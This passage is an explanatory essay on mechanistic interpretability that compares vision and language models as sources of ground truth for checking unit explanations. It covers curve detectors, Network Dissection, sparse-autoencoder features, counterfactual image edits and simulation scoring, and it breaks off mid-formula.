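# Vision or language: which offers better ground truth for checking interpretations of neural networks

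## What it means to check an interpretation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts inside trained neural networks do. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the name of a scene or a guess at the next word. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers set by training on examples. Because no programmer chose these numbers, no design document records what any part is for. Researchers have to find out by experiment, and they usually report what they find in a short statement, such as "this part detects curves" or "this part fires on legal text."

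Such a statement is an interpretation, or explanation, and it can be wrong. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and they complain that researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Checking an interpretation requires ground truth, a standard set independently of the interpretation and used to judge whether it is right. The standards available depend partly on the network's modality, the kind of data it takes in. Researchers have studied images (vision) and text (language) the most.

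### Units and activations

An interpretation is usually about a unit, which is any part of a network that gives one number per input. This number is the unit's activation, and researchers say the unit fires when its activation is high. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies the word "unit" to single neurons, channels of an image network, and directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

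Take unit 115 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. They ran held-back photographs through the network, picked out the nine on which unit 115 was most active, and highlighted the region of each picture that drove the activation. What the nine have in common is beds. Inputs that researchers pick out in this way are top-activating examples, and they are the simplest starting point for an interpretation in either modality. (Another is feature visualization, in which a computer synthesizes an image to make the unit as active as possible.)

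Single neurons often make poor units, because many respond to a jumble. In a very small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They looked for better units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Let *a* be the list of 512 neuron activations at one token (a word or a fragment of one). The sparse autoencoder approximates it as

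*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*₄₀₉₆*d*₄₀₉₆

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction in the space of neuron activations, and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Training favors an accurate sum and penalizes large values of *f*, so on any one token most of the *f*s are zero. Each *f* is again a unit, since it gives one number per input, and researchers call it a feature.

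One of these features, A/1/3450, fires on text in Arabic script. Anyone who looked only at neurons would miss it, because the neuron whose activations follow it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script is only a small part of that mixture.

### Labels, responses and causes

"Unit 115 detects beds" can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each. A content label describes what an input contains, such as a bed in a photograph or Arabic script in a token, without referring to the network. A response claim is about which inputs activate a unit and which do not. A causal claim is about how the network's output changes when somebody changes the unit's activation.

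Every label for what an image shows can be correct while the claim about what the unit responds to is false. Unit 115's nine top images all show beds, so a person who labeled them "furniture" would be right about each one but would have no grounds for thinking that the unit fires on chairs. Top-activating examples include only inputs on which the unit is active, so they cannot show that an interpretation is too broad.

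Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of an invented unit that fires on pets. They test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires only on the dogs and the cat.

| Explanation | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | Overlap (both, divided by either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
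| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even when every picture is labeled correctly, a researcher who looks only at activating pictures cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and one who looks only at pictures that fit the explanation cannot tell "pet" from "dog". A claim about what a network responds to therefore needs both tests.

An explanation can also leave out a whole class of inputs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who tested it only on cats would label every picture correctly but wrongly conclude that it is a cat detector.

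The Arabic feature shows the same gap in text, where the labels are even less open to dispute. The Unicode standard assigns Arabic characters to fixed blocks, and Bricken and colleagues used those blocks to score how likely each token was to be Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. The claim that the feature fires only on Arabic script therefore holds well for strong activations and badly for weak ones. The claim that it fires on all Arabic script is false, because it does not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different feature fires instead. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the Arabic score is 0.74, which is high but well below what the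 phrase "Arabic script feature" suggests.

Where an interpretation concerns meaning, translation can expose the gap. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took features that fire on an English sentence and on a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose machine-written descriptions name a topic. On Serbian versions of the same sentences these features failed to fire up to four times as often as on English rewordings. The topic had not changed, so the content label still held. (Karne treats the size of this gap as an upper bound, since the English and Russian sentences had served to select the features.)

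A true response claim can still leave the causal claim open. Even if unit 115 fires on beds and on nothing else, the nine photographs can't show whether the network uses it. To test this, Zhou and colleagues ablated the unit, setting its weights to zero so that it contributed nothing. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of place went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. This suggests that the unit hardly matters overall but matters a great deal for places with beds in them.

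*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) concluded that a unit's selectivity, meaning how strongly it favors one class of image, is a poor guide to its importance. In the same experiments, Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy but not for single classes. Removing a more selective unit caused a larger drop in accuracy on the class most affected by its removal.

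Bricken and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations, so its features could in principle reflect patterns in the training data that the network never uses. To test this in a language model, they set the Arabic feature to zero and found that the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while its prediction of a period improved. They also pinned the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a string of numbers, and judged the resulting text consistent with their interpretation. These experiments provide separate support for the causal claim about this one feature.

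More selective features do not always have larger causal effects. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines ten features of a language model that each respond to a person's name. The feature for "Sid" is the most selective, at 321 to 1, and ablating it produces a drop of 0.34 on the study's measure of causal effect. The feature for "Carol" has a ratio of only about 14 to 1, but ablating it produces a drop of 0.60. Across the ten features, selectivity and causal effect have a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, this correlation is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, so it is only weak evidence that selective features matter less, but it is a reason not to assume that they matter more.

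In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information present in a network from information that the network's later stages use.

### What could serve as the standard

Human labels are the obvious candidate. Zhou and colleagues compared activations with annotations that mark 1,198 visual concepts in a collection of images. Such labels don't depend on the network under study, but they describe only what the images contain. Somebody still has to compare them with the unit's activations, including on inputs that don't activate it, and a unit that responds to something outside the 1,198 concepts will be wrongly matched to the closest one. A mechanical rule like the Unicode one takes less work and covers every token, but few concepts have such a rule. Bricken and colleagues say that they picked their showcase features partly because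 they were easy to analyze, and that a simple rule for text about fantasy games, for example, would be hard to write.

Researchers can also ask people about the unit itself. Most commonly, raters look at top-activating examples and say whether the explanation fits, which fills in only the first column of numbers in the table above. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks, asking participants to predict where a feature will fire on a new image and describe what it represents. They analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering six vision models. People's skill at finding patterns can mislead them in such studies. Sharkey and colleagues note that top-activating examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, and that interpreters may read their own concepts into a network that works with unfamiliar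 ones.

Human judging takes a lot of time, so researchers increasingly use another model as the judge. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a second vision network to label the pixels of each image, and matched units to concepts that way. For text, the usual method is simulation scoring, in which a language model reads the explanation and predicts the unit's activations from it. With both methods, the judge's mistakes become part of the standard. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also points out that scores for automatic explanations can be high even on random structure. A good score therefore means little without a random control, which is the same test run on a network or dictionary whose relevant parts are untrained.

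None of these standards tests the causal claim, which requires intervening on the network, as in the ablations above. But interventions can mislead in either direction. Several units may do the same job, so removing one changes little; *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this redundancy as a reason to distrust tests on single units. Bau and colleagues found that removing as few as 20 units could destroy a network's ability to recognize a class, while keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 in the layer left it mostly intact. When researchers ablate attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens, later components make up some of the loss, and Hu and colleagues stress that the amount varies from input to input. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the removed part with the response of the rest of the network. Even a clear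 effect holds only for the inputs and the kind of change tested.

The remaining option is to put a known computation into the network. Researchers can set a small network's weights by hand, compile a simple program into them, or train a network to contain a planted mechanism, a computation they deliberately put there. They then know what at least some of the parts do and can check whether an interpretation method recovers it. This tests the method but provides no direct evidence about unit 115 or any other unit that arose in ordinary training. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a field that relies on toy models may end up with methods that fail on realistic ones.

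### The question, stated precisely

No single standard covers all of this, so whether vision or language offers better ground truth depends on what the ground truth is for. For content labels, response claims and causal claims separately, we can compare whether images or text give a standard that is more independent, more complete and easier to apply. A standard is independent to the extent that neither the interpretation nor the network helped determine it. It is complete if it covers all the inputs or changes on which the claim could fail, including inputs that don't activate the unit. It is easy to apply if checking one more unit takes little effort. The Unicode rule does very well on all three criteria as a source of labels for Arabic script, but it can't show whether the model uses the feature.

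Researchers differ on whether vision or language offers better ground truth. Some favor vision because people can see what a picture contains and can make pictures to test a unit. Olah and colleagues, for example, drew curves at varying angles to check a family of curve detectors. Others favor language because its units are easier to put into words than those of vision models, a contrast drawn in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). A text model's output can also be checked against a definite next token, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists as a convenience of working with text. A third view is that neither modality supplies ground truth by itself, because what a result can establish depends on what the researcher observed or changed, whatever the kind of data, as the arguments of Hu and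 colleagues and of Joshi and colleagues imply.

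## Why vision may offer better ground truth

Vision may offer better ground truth partly because researchers can create images to specification. To test a claim about curves, a researcher can draw one at 30 degrees, redraw it at 35, and know both angles without consulting the network or asking a rater.

The most thorough use of this freedom is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of ten neurons in InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. The team expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They chose curve detectors because curves are easy to generate and because the neurons sit only a few layers from the input, so researchers can follow every connection back to the pixels. Curve detectors were also only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which most of the field already accepted.

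### Testing a curve detector

Under this interpretation, each of the ten neurons responds to curves of one orientation, whatever their color, brightness or texture, and fires less as the curve turns away from that orientation. Together, the ten are supposed to cover all orientations. None should have a second, unrelated trigger, and all should respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany curves. Cammarata and colleagues call this last part "causality", but like the rest of the interpretation, it is a claim about what the neurons respond to.

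Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that curve neurons detect curves, and the evidence for each could have counted against that interpretation. One argument uses feature visualization, which synthesizes images that strongly excite a neuron. A neuron with two favorite stimuli, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, should yield pictures of both. The curve neurons yielded curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. This result provides little evidence about inputs that excite a neuron only moderately, and researchers separately dispute how far to trust synthesized images.

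For moderate activations, the team used photographs. Nick Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how neuron 3b:379 had responded to them. The sample had equal numbers of images from each band of activation, including negative values, which the network sets to zero before passing them on. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated", and "opposing curve", which meant a curve misaligned by more than 45 degrees. The labels separated cleanly by activation, with well-aligned curves at the top. If the neuron detected something else, the labels should have been scattered across the bands.

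Many of the top images showed clocks, so the neuron could still have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379. The neuron's input is the sum of these products plus a constant, so each product is exactly what one earlier activation contributed. Pictures made from the products showed the curves in the images, which is evidence against the neuron being a clock detector.

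Many photographs activated the neuron although Cammarata had seen no curve in them. The contribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of these, and the paper suggests that the neuron had detected curves that Cammarata, who was seeing afterimages by then, had missed. That may well be right, but it means using the network to correct the human labels, and only where the correction favors the interpretation, so the labels lose some of their independence. Strong activations are also so rare that the neuron seems to fire weakly or not at all on most images with curves. The paper doesn't report how many curves the neuron detects, because labeling errors would dominate the figure. Instead, it weights images by activation and finds that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output. It attributes the rest to labeling errors and misfires.

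Rotation gives a cleaner test because it changes a photograph by a known amount. The team rotated images that excite one curve neuron. As each neuron's activation faded, the next one's rose, all the way around the circle. If the ten neurons were detecting ten different things, rotating an image until one neuron's activation faded would not reliably have excited its neighbor.

Drawn curves removed the labeling problem. The team varied orientation and curvature in small steps and recorded the activation at every combination. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, whereas a neuron tied to one size of curve would have responded only in a single small patch of the map. Changing a curve's color or filling it in made little difference. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons also responded to a wider range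 of orientations when the curve was tighter. This makes geometric sense because a tighter arc contains more orientations, and a full circle contains them all.

The neurons respond weakly to straight edges, so they might detect any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the team drew angles, in which two straight lines meet at a corner. Activation rose when either line matched the direction of the neuron's preferred curve, and it was highest where the whole corner most resembled that curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the peak activation grew at every stage, which shouldn't happen if the neuron responds only to orientation. Angles are only one of many rival explanations, though, and it is impossible to test every shape.

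The same map also contained thin streaks where a barely visible change in the curve moved the activation by several standard deviations. The claim that activation falls off gradually therefore holds overall but not in these streaks. Finding them required drawings at closely spaced settings.

The remaining three arguments rely on the network's weights. Olah and colleagues looked at the five-by-five grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve. For early detectors of the opposite orientation, the weights along that curve are negative, and the whole pattern rotates with the detectors' orientation. Strong weights from an unrelated feature would have revealed a second trigger that the test images had missed. The team saw no sign of one, although many small weights remain unexplained. They also looked at which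 later units use the curve detectors, and found units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. If the curve detectors had mainly fed into units unrelated to shape, that would have been evidence against the interpretation.

Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set about 50,000 weights in an empty network by hand, following their own account of how edges combine into lines and lines into curves. If that account had lacked an essential step, the artificial neurons would have failed on the drawn curves. They approximated InceptionV1's own neurons across a range of radii and orientations, so the described algorithm is enough to produce the behavior on drawings. InceptionV1 may do more than this, and the handmade version lacks its tolerance for changes of color and texture.

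The seven arguments give very strong evidence that the curve detectors respond to curves, and they trace connections that the network could use. But none of them involves removing the detectors and measuring how the classifier's answers change, so other experiments are needed to test whether the detectors affect those answers.

### The same drawings, later units

Drawn curves have stayed useful longer than the description of the neurons has. In the original plots, the ten neurons left gaps at some orientations. Cammarata and colleagues partly explained these gaps by pointing to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found more curve detectors that fill most of the gaps.

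*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) then replaced the dictionary's single directions with blocks of several directions that work together. One block covered every orientation as a connected whole. On this account, the neurons and the sparse-autoencoder features had both divided a single continuous quantity, the orientation of the curve, into pieces. The block also explained an old oddity, that the responses of some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. These neurons follow a component of the block that completes two cycles per full turn.

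The idea that the network stores curves as a set of separate detectors did not hold up well. The angle of a drawn curve still held up as ground truth because it is the same whether researchers study neurons, features or blocks, and they could use it to compare all three on equal terms.

The test also works on other kinds of network. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* filled every patch with a curve, varied the angle and curvature, and plotted each feature's highest activation at each angle. These plots show which angles can activate a feature, but not whether other curves at the same angle fail to activate it.

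Position in the image is another property that needs no human label. To find features that respond to where a patch is, the same study measured how much a feature's firing reveals about position:

*I* = (1/*T*) × the sum over positions of [ *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ]

*T* is the number of positions, *p* is how often the feature fires at a given position, and *q* is how often it fires overall. Suppose an image has four patches and a feature always fires on the top left one and never elsewhere. Then *q* is 0.25. The top left patch contributes log 4, or 1.39, the other three contribute 0.29 each, and *I* is their average, about 0.56. A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores zero. The study used a cutoff of 0.05 and reports that position detectors were clearly separated from other features. Tokens also have positions, so this check gives vision no advantage.

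### Labels for every pixel

Spending months on ten neurons is slow when networks have thousands. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied each unit in less depth to cover many more. They gathered photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials and other visual concepts, so that a program could compare every unit with every concept.

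The procedure has a few steps. For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges the unit's map of activations to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above that level. Then it scores the overlap between the marked pixels and the human mask for each concept, as in the pets example, but counting pixels over all the images together instead of whole pictures. Take an invented unit and three photographs:

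| Photograph | Pixels the unit marks | Pixels labeled "bed" | Pixels in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 400 | 600 | 300 |
| Living room with curtains | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Youth hostel | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 1,000 | 300 |

Together the two regions cover 600 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,300 pixels, so the score is 300 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.23. The score is lower because the unit fires on the curtains, where there is no bed, and because it misses a bed in the hostel. It therefore tests both whether the unit fires only on beds and whether it fires on all of them. It also depends on where in the picture the unit fires, so a unit that fires on the bedroom window gets no credit for the bed next to it.

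*Network Dissection* counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if their overlap exceeded 0.04, and our unit easily meets that standard for beds. But the unit might actually respond to rumpled cloth, which would explain the curtains and the neatly made beds in the hostel. If nobody has drawn masks for rumpled cloth, the unit is labeled "bed" because that is the closest concept on the list. The low cutoff makes such mismatches more likely, since a label can pass while describing only a small part of what the unit does.

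Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a long list of concepts would produce a match for anything. They mixed a layer's units at random into new directions that together carried the same information. Far fewer of the mixed directions matched a concept, so the matches reflect something about the original units.

Human masks are also less useful for deciding what to call a thing than for showing where it is. Joseph and Nanda (2024) point out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that vision has no standard dictionary like a language model's list of tokens. A yellow patch on a photograph of a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". Their field has mostly relied on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, under which a photograph of a man eating a burrito is labeled only "burrito", with no mention of the man,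 his shirt or the cutlery.

This problem affects even curves deeper in the network. In the layer after 3b, Cammarata and colleagues found a unit that looked like an upward-facing curve detector with odd responses at two other angles. In photographs, it fires on the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. They prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and concede that around this layer, whether to describe a unit as detecting an abstract shape or a real-world object becomes a judgment call.

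### Scenes built from known parts

If a computer renders the scene, nobody has to label it afterwards, because the program already contains each object's position. Two test sets use these positions to grade attribution methods, which produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered to a network's answer. These methods explain whole answers rather than single units, but both kinds of explanation pose the same problem of finding a standard to check them against.

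CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), consists of rendered scenes of simple solids, with questions about them. If the question asks for the color of the small sphere, the sphere's pixels are the ground truth. One of the scores is the share of the heat map's total that falls on those pixels, so a heat map with 70% of its weight on the sphere scores 0.7. There is no doubt about where the sphere is, but the test assumes that a network that answers correctly used only the sphere. The network may also have used the larger sphere beside it to judge which one was small, and a heat map that accurately showed this would score lower.

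FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), gets around this by changing the scene. Its images show 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A researcher can render the same bird from the same viewpoint without its beak and measure how far the classifier's score falls. The drop shows how much the beak mattered to this network, and the heat map has to agree with it. This is much closer to a causal standard, though it changes the input, not a unit inside the network.

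Both tests are exact because their networks learn from a restricted set of images, either solids or cartoon birds, and a method that works on those could still fail on photographs. Rendered images can also test units in ordinary networks. For a unit in InceptionV1 that seems to detect dog heads in any pose, Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional model of a dog to produce heads at every angle. They add that such tests take a lot of effort for higher-level features. A program can vary the two numbers that define an arc much more easily than it can vary everything that makes a dog's head look like one.

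### Networks whose correct output is known

So far, the known answer has been a fact about the input. A commenter on Joseph and Nanda's post makes an argument for vision based on the output instead. For some image networks in practical use, the correct output is known for every input.

An image autoencoder compresses a picture and then restores it, so the right output is the original picture. The image generator Stable Diffusion contains such an autoencoder, which the commenter notes is tiny compared with language models, though understanding it would be a considerable achievement. Other networks store a single scene and return what is at any given coordinates. A researcher can build a complicated scene in modeling software, train such a network on pictures of it, and use the software to look up the right answer for any point in the scene.

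Language models offer no comparable ground truth. Suppose that a text reads "She put the cup on the" and continues with "table". A model should give a probability to every possible next token, but the text shows only that "table" came next this time. Nobody knows whether the right probability for "table" was 40% or 60%, or what it was for "counter". If removing a unit lowers the probability of "table" from 50% to 45%, a researcher can report that the word became less likely, but cannot say whether the model's prediction moved closer to the ideal or further away. A researcher who removes a unit from the autoencoder can measure the error at every pixel.

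Knowing the correct output helps in testing causal claims, because researchers can measure where and by how much an intervention makes the output worse, not just whether the output changed. Image classifiers lack this advantage. The commenter groups them with language models, since nobody knows the ideal probabilities for 1,000 categories either. InceptionV1, the network containing vision's best-studied units, is a classifier. The commenter also grants that text autoencoders exist, but argues that in vision the convenient networks are already ones that people care about. Even with an autoencoder, the smallest achievable error is unknown, because a network that compresses its input generally can't restore it perfectly. Researchers also can't determine from the correct image alone what each unit should have contributed to it.

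### Concepts without names

The same commenter also argues that language may look easier to interpret than it is, because we already have words for its parts. Researchers studying a language model tend to start from a concept that grammar or common sense supplies, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and then look for the part of the model that handles it. They are less likely to look for a category that is useful to the model but that no one has named. When a unit fits no familiar word, they may blame the method or call the unit uninterpretable.

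With images, people have far fewer ready-made concepts below the level of whole objects. A reply in the thread adds that people developed language to divide the world into pieces that suit them, so text is already in a form they can interpret. On this view, success with text could partly reflect how speakers had already divided up the world.

InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that few people would have thought to look for. They respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other only smooth variation. Olah and colleagues, who named them high-low frequency detectors, were puzzled by them at first, but the neurons turned out to make sense as a way of finding the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. All seven tests used on curves apply to them with small changes, because a program can render patches of fine and coarse texture as easily as arcs.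 *Network Dissection* would have missed these neurons unless its list of concepts had already included this one.

But a claim about a feature isn't more likely to be true because the feature has no name. Researchers working with text may be tempted to stop too early, and then the test may not be independent of the interpretation, because if both use the same everyday word, they can share the same mistake. Vision helps only where the researcher can replace the word with something measurable. For early units, that is usually an angle, a radius or a level of detail. For a unit in a late layer, there may be no measurable replacement, and then an unnamed visual concept is harder to check than a named one in text, because nobody knows which images to collect.

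### Changing one thing in an image

Many of these tests require two inputs that differ in only one respect. Meeting this requirement is vision's most serious difficulty, and it matters most for causal claims.

In a common causal experiment, a researcher runs a network twice, once on an ordinary input and once on a corrupted version, then copies one component's activation from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the component carries some of the information that differed between the two inputs. The conclusion can be no more specific than that difference, so if two sentences differ only in a name, the experiment shows only that the component has something to do with the name.

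Images have no such piece to swap. Researchers can add random noise, blur a region or paint it gray, but the result is often unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's answer may then change because the image is strange, not because the relevant information is gone. Drawn curves have a milder form of this problem. An activation 24 standard deviations above the average shows that the drawings push a neuron well outside its usual range. The streaks in the map show how large an effect a change too small to notice can have in that range.

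Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that researchers have done little to explore the insides of multimodal models, which take in pictures and text together, because they lack effective ways to corrupt images. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, name another obstacle for vision research, a shortage of accessible software and trained models, but better software would not solve the problem of how to corrupt images.

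Rudman presents NOTICE as the remedy, a method that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues described in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024). It avoids noise by using pairs of real images that differ in one element of their meaning, such as who is acting or what they are doing. For text, it swaps one word for another. The team used these pairs to run the copying experiment on BLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. In the part of the model where text draws on the image, they found a set of attention heads that contributed across several tasks.

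Both images in a NOTICE pair are natural, so the result can no longer be due to a strange input. But two photographs always differ in more than one element. A photograph of a child sitting and another of a child standing will also differ in the light, the background and the child. A head that changes the answer may carry information about any of these, so the researcher needs many pairs to average out the incidental differences. Swapping a word on the text side introduces far fewer of them.

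FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts in its training images, so a bird without a beak is nothing new to the classifier, and the rest of the picture stays the same. Only a team that trains its own network can do this. For existing models, Rudman describes a compromise called VisualCounterfact, which edits the pixels of a real object to change its color, size or texture, for example by turning a yellow banana purple. The change is clean and the banana is still recognizable, but its new color conflicts with what the model has learned about bananas. Rudman's team used that conflict to locate a mechanism that controls whether a model answers with the color in the picture or the color it learned in training. The same conflict would get in the way of a researcher who only wanted to know which units respond to yellow.

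Joseph and Nanda's work on a vision transformer shows what a successful intervention can and can't establish. They copied the activation of a single attention head, and the network's answer flipped from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". This is direct evidence that the head can determine the answer in this case. They list as an open problem whether it does the same for other pictures of cats and dogs.

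## Why language may offer better ground truth

The simplest reason to prefer language is that a test takes only as long as typing a sentence. A language model's input and output are both text, and so is the explanation of a unit, so a claim about a unit nearly specifies how to test it.

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli et al., 2024) lists several neurons that OpenAI researchers described in the language model GPT-2 XL. One fires on "had", but only in hypothetical settings. A researcher can test this by running "If she had left earlier, she would have caught the train" and "She had a sandwich on the train" through the model and comparing the activations on "had". Another neuron fires on "together" only when "get" comes before it. Both descriptions make it clear which sentences should activate the neuron and which similar ones should not, and a researcher can simply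 write them. The equivalent test for InceptionV1's dog-head unit needs a three-dimensional model of a dog.

Image generators have narrowed this gap. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe MAIA, a system in which a language model investigates vision units by generating pictures with Stable Diffusion and altering images with an image editor. But the test then depends on another network. If a unit doesn't activate on a generated picture of a dog's head seen from behind, the explanation may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn something else. A language model can also write a bad test sentence, but a person can usually spot one by reading it.

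Text is also useful as a network's output. When a researcher amplifies a unit in a language model, the model produces different text, which people can read.

### Simulation scoring

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the testing of claims about what a neuron responds to. They applied their method to 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately.

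*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and took the five with the highest activations for each neuron. A larger model, GPT-4, acted as the explainer, using these excerpts and the activation at every token to write a short description of what the neuron fires on. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, using the description to predict how active the neuron would be, from 0 to 10, on each token of new excerpts shown without their activations. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

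Take an invented neuron, a sentence of five tokens and two competing explanations:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "movement on foot" | Predicted from "verbs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ran | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| home | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sang | 0 | 0 | 8 |

To calculate the correlation, we subtract each column's average from its entries, multiply the real and predicted differences for each token, and add up the products. We then divide this sum by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences. For "movement on foot" this gives 54 ÷ √(62 × 48), or about 0.99. For "verbs" it gives 40 ÷ √(62 × 76.8), or about 0.58, because the simulator wrongly predicted that the neuron would fire on "sang".

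A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, so the score measures how well the explanation predicts the pattern of activations, not their size.

This standard for response claims has several advantages. The real activations come from the model under study, so nobody has to label anything, and the explanation played no part in producing them. They also exist for every token, including the many on which the neuron is inactive, so an explanation can lose points for being too broad or too narrow. The weakness, as with any model used as a judge, is that the simulator makes mistakes.

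The original scores for GPT-4's explanations of neurons were low, averaging 0.15 according to Pichat and colleagues. OpenAI reports in a summary of the work that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, though Pichat and colleagues note that the human explanations also scored low. Lee and colleagues later repeated the scoring with simpler prompts and a weaker simulator. GPT-4's explanations of randomly chosen neurons averaged about 0.12 whichever prompt the researchers used.

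A low score can mean that the explanation is bad or that the neuron has no short explanation. One experiment by Bills and colleagues points to the second possibility. They searched for directions that would be easy to explain, alternately writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to better fit the simulator's predictions. In one layer, Atkinson and Feucht report, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the scoring method can give high scores to suitable units, but not that the model uses those directions, since the search optimized the score itself.

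Bills and colleagues also checked whether a good correlation means anything for the model's output. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the model ran, and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved from their original values. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average. The ablation score is

1 − (average shift with predicted activations) ÷ (average shift with the neuron's mean)

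If the predictions shift the output by 0.02 and the mean shifts it by 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05, or 0.6. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no more useful than the mean score 0. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this measure, which takes much more computation. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that on random text alone, most explanations had ablation scores very close to 0. It found much the same in vision. In one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, existing explanation methods averaged 0.02 at most, and the paper's own best method reached 0.07.

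These results are from 2023, and the method has since become cheaper and better. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Transluce, an interpretability company, generated several candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) reports that Transluce's descriptions surpass human ones on automated measures.

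### Reading a unit's effect on the output

Even a perfect simulation score would not settle what a neuron causes. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might help the model count sentences, and its activations would look the same either way.

Here the vocabulary is useful. A language model ends by converting an internal vector into one score per token, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher its probability. The conversion is mostly a single matrix multiplication, and the direction that a unit adds to the model's internal vector has the same form as that vector. Researchers can therefore put the direction itself through the final step:

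*w* = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*)

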